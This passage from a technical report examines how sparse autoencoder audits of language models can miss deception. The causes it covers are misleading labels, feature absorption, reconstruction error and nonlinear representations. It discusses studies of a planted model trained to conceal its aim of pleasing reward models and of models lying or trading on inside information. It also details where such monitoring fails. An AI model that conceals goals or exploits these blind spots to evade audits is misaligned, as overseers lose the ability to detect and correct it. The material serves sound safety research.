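In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked at whole patterns of activity without relying on labels. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, then sorted its responses into executed trades, trades it found but did not execute, and refusals. They plotted the latent activations on a two-dimensional map that places similar patterns close together. Executed trades and refusals formed separate clusters. They suggest that unlabelled activations carry a signal not captured by the labels.

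The difference between the two groups may reflect the topic of the text. The latents that differed most included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order would normally contain quantities and trading instructions that a refusal lacks. The map also showed separate clusters for an 8B model, although the groups were defined by the 70B model's responses. If the smaller model was only processing the same text, its activations cannot reflect the larger model's decision to trade. Trading on inside information is also misconduct rather than a lie, so the experiment is not directly comparable to the game.

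There is better evidence that a dictionary can preserve a signal of deception even if no label reveals it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes trained on the latents of Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as probes trained on its full activations.

### Why a good label can hide low recall

The labelling model receives only passages where a latent fires, often those where it fires most strongly, so it receives none where the concept is present but the latent stays off.

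Suppose a collection of 10 million passages contains 1,000 lies. A latent fires on 300 of them and on 10 other passages. Its precision as a lie detector is 300 out of 310, or 97 per cent, and its feature recall is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent. The labelling model reads the 20 passages with the strongest activations, all of which contain lies, and writes "lies". The label would be the same if the latent had missed 70,000 lies instead of 700, because the labelling model reads only passages on which the latent fires.

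Scoring the label may not reveal the problem either, because missed lies are rare among the passages on which the latent does not fire. A random sample of 100 of those passages has about a 0.7 per cent chance of including a missed lie, so the label will get an almost perfect score.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the simpler example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the text follows "Hello", the label will probably just mention "Tom" and will still get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the latents' activity. About half of the labels were nearly perfect. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, so the latents stayed off on some of the text their labels described.

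A label can also misdescribe the few passages it is based on. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a latent labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The latent did not fire on any of the texts the researchers generated from that label. It responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent was labelled as third-person singular verbs, but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. An auditor can repeat this test with little effort by writing new passages that fit a label and checking whether the latent fires.

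An auditor skips useful evidence when a label is too narrow, such as "swindlers in fiction" for a latent that also fires on the model's own lies. If the label is too broad, the auditor relies on a latent that covers only part of the subject. For example, a latent labelled "lying" might fire only on swindlers in fiction. Whether that counts as a wrong label or low recall is partly a matter of description. The auditor can correct the label to "swindlers in fiction" and stop relying on the latent to catch lies.

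### Latents without a usable label

Some latents may not have an accurate short description. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assessed labels for 16,384 latents from Gemma-2-9B, with three language models supplying a label for each latent. Three interpretability experts each judged a small number of latents, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45 to 51 per cent of latents were well explained, and another 43 to 46 per cent fired on passages with no coherent pattern.

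These shares are rough. Each expert personally assigned a final category to only about 100 latents. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' and the classifier's categories with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the team had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier only 0.23 to 0.29. When Kim and colleagues relied on automatic scores alone instead of the experts, 58 per cent of the latents without a coherent pattern passed as well explained.

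An auditor also cannot easily use automatic interpretability scores to choose a better dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that statistically significant differences between SAE designs are hard to detect with these scores.

Latents can also be missing from a searchable list because the supplier removed them. Goodfire, which provided the steering dashboard for the snail game and the labels for *AuditBench*, filters out latents that it considers harmful. It removed about 30 per cent of the latents from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent (roughly 2,300 of about 65,000) from its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. An auditor who uses a supplier's list should ask what it leaves out, since an audit most needs the latents for harmful behaviour.

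### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption, a systematic reason that a latent can miss instances of its concept. It happens when one concept always implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a model represents "short", it may also represent "starts with S".

Suppose "starts with S" has direction $\mathbf{u}$ and "short" has direction $\mathbf{v}$, where the two are perpendicular and have length 1. If we ignore everything else in the activation, the word "sun" gives $\mathbf{u}$ and "short" gives $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. The SAE can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways.

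| | One latent per concept | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "starts with S" latent | $\mathbf{u}$ | $\mathbf{u}$ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $\mathbf{v}$ | $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ |
| Strengths on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

With absorption, the "short" latent supplies both directions by itself, and the "starts with S" latent stays off. This can happen when the encoder weights for the "starts with S" latent are $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}$, which give a strength of 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short", where the two parts cancel. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours absorption. In a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents, absorption frees a place for another latent.

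Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

The same pattern appeared in Gemma Scope. A latent that otherwise detected words starting with S well did not fire on "short", although a probe on the full activations could classify the word correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name that letter far more than removing any other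 latent did.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study found a similar case in Gemma-2-9B. One latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own latent. The expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two latents side by side.

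The same effect could occur with deception. Suppose lies about a player's role in a game are common enough to have their own latent. The SAE could build the general deception direction into that role latent and keep the "deception" latent off whenever the role latent fires. An auditor would then see a latent labelled something like "hidden roles in party games". This would fit what DeLeeuw and colleagues saw in Gemma, but they did not test for it.

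### How sensitivity changes with dictionary size

First letters are easy to study because it is clear which words start with S. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test that needs neither a known concept nor a label. They collected 15 short passages on which a latent fired and had a language model write 10 new passages with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They left labels out of the prompt after early trials in which adding an automatic label made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, probably because some labels were too general.

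The method depends on the new passages resembling the old ones. Tian and colleagues therefore showed human judges a mix of passages that had failed to activate a latent, passages that had activated it, and unrelated passages. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failures as indistinguishable from the latent's known examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it, so most of the failures came from the latents rather than from poorly written passages.

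Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about 1 million. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, and it also appeared in seven other SAE designs. At a given size, dictionaries that allowed more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Absorption would predict both trends, since a larger dictionary has room for more specific latents and a tighter limit on activity makes the SAE more likely to merge concepts. This weakens the case for auditors using a wider dictionary to find missing concepts, because it may add latents for rare concepts while making existing latents less reliable.

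Even a latent with a good interpretability score can have low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with a score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

The averages are probably too optimistic for a safety audit. Tian and colleagues excluded both latents that fired on fewer than 15 passages in 2 million tokens and latents that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. These filters removed 79 per cent of the latents in the 1-million-latent dictionaries. Latents for rare or context-dependent behaviour were therefore the least likely to be tested.

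High sensitivity in this sense also does not guarantee high feature recall for the concept an auditor cares about. If a "deception" latent fires only on stories about swindlers, the language model will write more such stories, and the latent may fire on all of them. Its sensitivity would then be 1.0 even if it never fired when the audited model itself lied.

### Concealment in a planted model

An auditor who has examples of the behaviour can find latents without using labels. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up Hoffend's comparison of concealment and confession in an open copy of the model that hides its aim of pleasing reward models. For each of 3,573 prompts, he compared one response that concealed the aim with one that admitted it. He averaged the model's activations over each response, passed the average through an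 SAE with 65,536 latents, and compared how strongly each latent activated in the two groups. After a correction for testing so many latents, 43 differed significantly.

He described only two of the 43, and neither description mentions concealment or reward models. One latent fired most strongly on stock phrases in which an AI describes itself as a helpful assistant. The other fired on praise for a question followed by a change of subject. A search for "deception" or "hidden goal" would have missed both. The count of 43 may also be slightly off, because one of the five example latents has a p-value of 0.0000045, above the stated threshold of 0.00000076.

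Part of the difference comes from the wording of the responses. When the original Llama model, which had no objective to conceal, processed the same text, the praise latent still differed by 0.020 between the groups, compared with 0.040 in the planted model. Another of the 43 latents showed almost no difference in the original model. Averaging over the whole conversation instead of the response alone also made the effect disappear, so an auditor who did that would have missed it.

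In the follow-up, Hoffend found that the latents associated with deflection appeared only after adversarial training, which taught the model to hide its objective when questioned. Training it to exploit the reward model's errors did not produce them. The latents therefore seem to reflect trained evasiveness, and a model with the same objective but without adversarial training might not show them.

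The confessions in this comparison came from the data used to build the planted model. A developer auditing a new model would have no such confessions, and could only use examples from a planted model and hope that the same latents are involved.

### Measuring feature recall on known instances

Before treating a latent's failure to fire as evidence that a behaviour is absent, an auditor should measure how often the latent fires when the behaviour is known to be present. For lying, the auditor can give the target model a fact and a reason to misstate it, then keep the responses that contradict the fact. The auditor also needs honest responses to closely matched prompts. In the snail game, these would be responses where the model admits to being a slug.

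The auditor then takes the latents that the audit would have watched and counts how many of the known lies activate them strongly enough to pass the tool's cut-offs. Repeating the count on the honest responses shows whether the latents respond to lying or just to the setting. If the secrecy latent fired on 95 per cent of both lies and honest answers, it would have high recall but would not distinguish them.

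Suppose the "deception" latent has a feature recall of 0.3, and an audit transcript contains five tokens on which the model is lying. If the latent fires independently on each token, it misses all five with probability $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so the audit detects the lie 83 per cent of the time. If the firings are fully dependent, the latent fires on all five tokens or none, and the audit detects the lie only 30 per cent of the time.

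Absorption makes the latent's misses likely to be strongly dependent when the five tokens belong to similar lies. If a more specific latent fires in place of the "deception" latent on lies about roles in a game, the "deception" latent will stay off for the whole game, however long it lasts. The auditor is therefore more likely to catch deception that includes ten different kinds of lie than deception that includes ten lies of one kind. Instead of guessing how dependent the misses are, the auditor can measure recall per transcript, which is the share of known deceptive transcripts in which the latent fires at least once.

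The number of examples also limits what the auditor can claim. If a latent fires in 15 of 50 deceptive transcripts, the measured recall is 0.3, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.44. If it fires in none of the 50, its true recall could still be about 0.06.

When recall is low, the auditor can look for other latents that fire on the missed lies but not on the matched honest answers. Adding them to the watch list may recover cases lost to absorption or bad labels, though the auditor needs to measure the new list on fresh transcripts to confirm this. The measured recall still applies only to lies like those in the test. A model that lies because a prompt tells it to win a game may activate different latents from one that lies to protect its own objective, and the auditor has no known instances of the second kind unless someone has planted them.

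## Signals left in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error contains whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct. Developers usually report the size of this error as an average over many tokens, which can be low even if the SAE completely fails to reconstruct the concept an audit is meant to find.

### Fraction of variance unexplained

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

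$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})\|^2}{V}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens, and $V$ is the total variance, the average squared distance between an activation and the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that returned the average activation for every token would have an FVU of 1. "Variance explained" is $1 - \text{FVU}$, so the figure of at least 65 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet means an FVU of at most 0.35. Tools that describe activations in free text, without a dictionary, also leave some variance unexplained.

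Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. When the model lies, the activation shifts by 4 along one direction, and half of the tokens come from lies. The two groups of tokens are then centred 2 above and 2 below the overall average along that direction, which adds a variance of 4. Lying accounts for 4 out of a total variance of 4,100, or about 0.1 per cent. But a threshold midway between the two groups is 2 standard deviations from the centre of each, so it classifies 97.7 per cent of tokens correctly.

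Suppose an SAE drops this direction and rebuilds every other one perfectly. The lost direction has a variance of 5 (its ordinary variance of 1 plus the 4 from lying), so the FVU is 5/4,100. The developer could truthfully report that the dictionary explains 99.88 per cent of the variance, although its latents contain no information about lying.

The score is even less sensitive when lies are rare. If only 1 token in 1,000 comes from a lie, lying adds a variance of about 0.016, or 0.0004 per cent of the total. The same threshold still correctly classifies 97.7 per cent of each group, because the distance between the lying and honest tokens has not changed.

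FVU also misses any signal that has the same strength on every token, because the signal is part of $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and the SAE can store it in its constant bias without using a latent. Signals present on most tokens cause a milder problem, because the sparsity penalty applies to them on each of those tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens and argues that they represent real features. An auditor should therefore not dismiss a latent as noise just because it is nearly always active.

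### When one direction dominates the score

The worked example assumed that all directions vary about equally, but in real models a few can be much larger than the rest. Many models produce massive activations, unusually large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan measured, 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction as a result. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the score splits into

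$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported FVU is roughly $(1-w)$ times the FVU outside that direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The FVU outside that direction was therefore about 890 times the reported FVU.

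The understatement was smaller in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, at a factor of about 2.1. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen it stayed at 99.7 per cent. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. This lowered the error on the rest by 33.9 per cent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models they tested, so most of the error remained.

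An auditor can ask for the FVU with the dominant direction removed, measured at the layer and on the prompts that the audit used. Both choices can affect the score. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, the FVU on the study's task prompts ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Even a corrected score is an average, so it could still hide the loss of the lying direction in the worked example.

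### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels and colleagues did the foundational study of what the error contains. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

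Their main tool was the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation,

$$B = \arg\min_{B'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|B'\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})\|^2.$$

The linear error is $B\mathbf{x}$ and the nonlinear error is $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}) - B\mathbf{x}$. The nonlinear part's share of the activation's variance is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\; \hat{\mathbf{x}} + B\mathbf{x}\big),$$

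where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $\mathbf{x}$ that the reconstruction and the linear error together account for.

The four-latent dictionary from the start of this report shows why the split is informative. No latent pointed along the third coordinate, so when the "legal text" latent is off, the error there is $x_3$, which a matrix can predict exactly. In the first coordinate, the "dates and scheduling" latent works but has a threshold. When the "sports results" latent is off, the error is 0.1 if $x_1$ is at least 0.2, and $x_1 - 0.1$ otherwise. No matrix can fit that bend exactly. A missing direction therefore tends to produce linear error, while the encoder's inaccuracies tend to produce nonlinear error.

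Across the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, a linear prediction from the activation accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length and 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector itself. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large groups of directions. Because the reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, they also checked whether $B$ was just undoing this shrinkage. If it were, the linear error would have pointed the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

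The contents of the nonlinear part are less clear. Engels and colleagues chose a dictionary whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer concepts that an SAE could learn, but the difference is modest.

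They suspect that most of it consists of mistakes the SAE itself introduces. To test this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise to the activations and to the SAE's output. The split recovered both amounts well, with correlations of 0.98 for the activation noise and 0.90 for the output noise. The split didn't work when they built the artificial activations from random directions, so the interpretation depends on real activations resembling the reconstructions.

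Another experiment added each part of the error back into the model along with the reconstruction. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. An auditor can't conclude from this that the nonlinear part holds information the model uses, because adding that part back also cancels the SAE's mistakes.

### What a larger dictionary buys

A developer might respond to a high FVU by training a larger dictionary. Engels and colleagues found that, at one middle layer of each Gemma model, a larger dictionary reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant, provided the number of active latents per token stayed the same. At four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

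Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30, and half of that error is nonlinear. If a larger dictionary removes two-thirds of the linear part, the FVU falls to 0.20, and the nonlinear share of the error rises from a half to three-quarters. Each further enlargement has less linear error to remove. Engels and colleagues extrapolated their results and expected some linear error to remain even in very large dictionaries.

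The larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as the smaller ones. The size of a small SAE's error on a token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a large SAE's error on that token well. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE to find the passages that a larger one will probably reconstruct poorly, and check whether they include the parts of the transcripts where a lie would matter.

A large error on a token is still a poor sign of a hidden concept. Suppose the SAE in the worked example fails to reconstruct 1,024 of the 4,096 directions, including the one for lying. The squared error on an honest token is then about 1,024 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45. A lie adds only 16 on average, too little to stand out from the ordinary variation. To detect the lie, the auditor would have to know which direction to check in the error.

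Later work suggests that the benefit of a larger dictionary depends on the layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. They describe the reconstruction loss of a dictionary with $n$ latents as

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls with size and $B$ is a floor that no dictionary can get below at a given sparsity. (This $B$ is a number, unrelated to the matrix above.) The shape of the activations at a layer predicted $\alpha$ better than the layer's depth did. On 150 artificial datasets, the error left at the largest dictionary size depended on how strongly the data curved. Only two dictionary sizes were available at every layer, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate the floor at just a few layers. A developer who has measured the gain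 from a larger dictionary at one layer shouldn't assume the same gain at another.

Extra latents can also go to concepts that the dictionary already covers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models concepts that occupy several dimensions instead of one. In its simplest example, the data form a circle, and SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divide it into smaller and smaller arcs. Each increase improves the reconstruction of the same circle and lowers the FVU, which an auditor could mistake for coverage of new concepts.

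Changing the training text may help more than adding latents. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. When they repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error, less of the error was linearly predictable, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. This is what one would expect if the general SAEs had been missing medical concepts. However, medicine is an easier target than deception because anyone can collect medical text.

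A developer can also keep the existing dictionary and train a second SAE on its reconstruction error, as *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) does for text from a chosen domain. The second SAE learns latents for what the first one missed, and the two outputs are added together. Auditors can then label and search these latents, which capture part of the error. But the SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on error left more than half of its variance unexplained, so a second dictionary would probably leave some error too.

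### Probes for harmful intent

An auditor can test whether the error contains a particular concept by training a probe for it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for harmful intent, meaning a user is asking for help with something harmful. They compared a probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with one on the SAE's reconstructions of the same activations. If the second probe does worse, the SAE has lost relevant information.

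The training set had 4,046 prompts, a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get a model to comply. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a count of its words. Another 3,850 prompts tested whether the probes worked out of distribution, using other sources and different jailbreaks and innocent tasks from those in the training set.

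Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe on activations scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 out of distribution. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the probe on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower out of distribution, where it ranked about 1 pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the probe on activations. Training the SAE further on chat data narrowed this gap from 0.048 to 0.039.

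One plausible explanation is that the training prompts contained many clues to harmful intent, so a probe could lose some and still succeed. Fewer clues work on unfamiliar prompts, and some of those may be in the reconstruction error. An auditor who compared the two probes only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE lost almost nothing.

Probes that used only a few latents also transferred worse. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, or that the dictionary may lack some of the directions that make it up. They also suggest that latents for misleading clues may have been as useful in training as latents for the real ones.

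The comparison slightly favours the ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to find flaws in an early version of their data, where only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed such clues before training the final probes. Without that cleaning, the ordinary probe might have relied on question marks and transferred less well.

A model's own deception may leave less trace in the text than a user's harmful intent, which usually leaves some sign in the prompt. These results therefore show that an SAE can lose safety-relevant information, but they do not directly show whether it loses information about deception. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

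### Probes for deception

The two kinds of probe performed about equally well in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the July 2026 study, but its scores show why this agreement is only weakly reassuring. The researchers trained probes at layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of their simplest probe and of an "upper-bound" probe trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half.

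| Kind of lie | Transfer: activations | Transfer: latents | Upper bound: activations | Upper bound: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful setting | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

In the transfer test, both probes scored close to chance on two kinds of lie and below chance on a third. The probe on activations hardly found the signal in these cases, so we can't tell from its tie with the probe on latents whether the SAE preserved the signal. The upper-bound probes did find a signal, and their scores were within 0.03 of each other on every kind of lie, which is evidence that the latents preserved most of what a linear probe could read.

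However, the upper-bound probes used activations from a question that the researchers appended after the lie, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The question may have brought out a representation of deception that was weaker or absent during the lie. The study also covers only one layer for SAEs and includes no significance tests. At a fixed threshold, the simplest probe caught fewer lies of every kind with latents than with activations. For denials of hazardous knowledge, it caught 13 per cent with latents and 32 per cent with activations, although a better threshold might narrow the gap.

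The two studies' results are more compatible than they look. Both found almost no loss when the test examples resembled the training examples. The loss in the DeepMind study appeared only on unfamiliar prompts, where the probe on activations was still nearly perfect. The deception probes had already failed on unfamiliar lies, so using the SAE could not lower their performance much further.

They also gave their probes different inputs. A linear probe on the reconstruction takes a weighted sum of its entries, with weights $\mathbf{w}$, and

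$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\, f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of latents, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a possible probe on the latents, but the reverse is not true. A probe on the latents can therefore do at least as well in principle, though with 131,072 latents and only 1,000 training examples it can also overfit. Neither result means that an auditor could have detected deception from individual latents, since a probe can combine thousands of latents whose labels have nothing to do with lying.

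### Comparing probes on activations, latents and error

An auditor can locate a concept by training the same kind of probe separately on the activation $\mathbf{x}$, the dictionary's latent strengths $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})$. The examples can be the lies and matched honest answers collected to measure feature recall. The auditor should keep at least one kind of lie out of training and report scores on it separately, because the DeepMind study found a drop in probe performance only on unfamiliar material.

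| Activation | Latents | Error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The dictionary captures the concept |
| High | Low | High | The concept is mostly in the error, and a clean search is no evidence about it |
| High | High | High | The latents carry the concept, and the error holds a remnant or a separate part of it |
| High | Low | Low | The concept needs both parts together, or the probes on the parts are poorly trained |
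| Low | Low | Low | A linear probe cannot read the concept at this layer, or the examples are bad |

An auditor should worry when a probe scores clearly lower on the latents than on the activation; a high score on the error is not alarming by itself. In the four-latent dictionary, the "dates and scheduling" latent works well, yet the error in its coordinate is 0.1 when $x_1$ is 2 and −0.1 when $x_1$ is 0. A probe could detect scheduling from that small difference alone.

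The auditor can also split the score of the probe trained on activations exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error, since $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}$. In the earlier example, the model used the third coordinate to represent that the user would not check the answer. A probe with weights $(0, 0, 1)$ gives that activation a score of 0.6, all of it from the error. The split needs no further training, so it is a useful check on the second and fourth patterns in the table.

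*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) reports part of this comparison for a model that predicts protein structures. A probe on all the latents together kept about 97 per cent of the score of a probe on activations in one section of the model, and about 82 per cent in another. The first section's dictionary therefore retains nearly all of the information, while the second's may leave a substantial part in the error. A probe on the error would help to show whether it does. Even in the first section, the best single latent for one common protein shape scored 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on activations, so an auditor who read latents one at a time would have missed much of what the dictionary contained.

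The auditor should tune each probe separately to keep the comparison fair, because the inputs differ in size and scale. Probes on latents are commonly trained on a selected subset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) keeps the latents whose average strength differs most between positive and negative training examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that about 1,000 latents out of 512,000 worked well for its probes. The auditor must select the latents using only training examples, or they will look better than they are.

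Small test sets can hide important losses in probe performance. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest examples, an AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so a loss of the size found in the DeepMind study would be hard to establish. Scoring all the probes on the same examples and comparing their scores on each one narrows the margin of error on the difference between probes.

The comparison is limited mainly by its need for labelled examples, which the auditor may lack for the kind of lie that matters most. Examples of other kinds of lie may be a poor substitute. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a probe trained on activations from other lies scored 0.35 on denials of hazardous knowledge, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The upper-bound probe, which had examples of such denials, scored 0.79. An auditor without the right examples could get low scores on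 all three inputs and wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the lie. A linear probe could also score low on all three if the model stores the concept in a curved or combined code.

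## Information stored in nonlinear form

Latents and linear probes both compare a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold, which works for a concept that the model stores along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models store concepts this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that models store some concepts as directions, from a strong version, that they store all concepts that way.

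Every successful probe supports the weak version. But an auditor who takes a clean feature search to mean that a model contains no deception relies on the strong version, at least for deception. (The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error is a separate matter, since Engels and colleagues suspect that most of it consists of the SAE's own mistakes.)

### Weekdays on a circle

The hypothesis has often included a second claim, that each concept needs only one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, an earlier paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), found exceptions. The researchers grouped SAE latents that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also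 had circles for days and months.

Some models calculate with these circles. On 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29. The researchers moved an activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for this task.

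An SAE tends to cover such a circle with many latents. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the seven days are evenly spaced. The SAE could cover the plane with four latents pointing right, left, up and down, with opposite directions needing separate latents because strengths cannot be negative. Rebuilding a day at angle $\theta$ would take a total strength of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27 over the seven days. With seven latents, each pointing at one day, one latent with strength 1 is enough. The sparsity penalty falls from $1.27\lambda$ to $\lambda$, so training favours one latent per day if the dictionary is large enough.

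Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs. Different latents responded to different weekdays. With calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. The researchers warn that someone who inspects these latents one at a time may find no meaning in them or misinterpret them.

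As with the latents that together identify New York City, the group can represent something that no single label describes. If a model represented how closely a user checks its work as a position on a curve, the SAE might cover that curve with latents labelled "casual thanks", "requests for sources" and "line-by-line corrections". Searching the labels for "oversight" would then return none of these latents.

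An auditor can look for such groups, but grouping latents by the similarity of their directions is unreliable. When Bhalla and colleagues tried it, they failed to recover the groups for colours, days and temperature. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, and which rarely do, worked better and also revealed a curve for uncertainty in scientific measurements that the researchers had not known about. Bhalla and colleagues still call this a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

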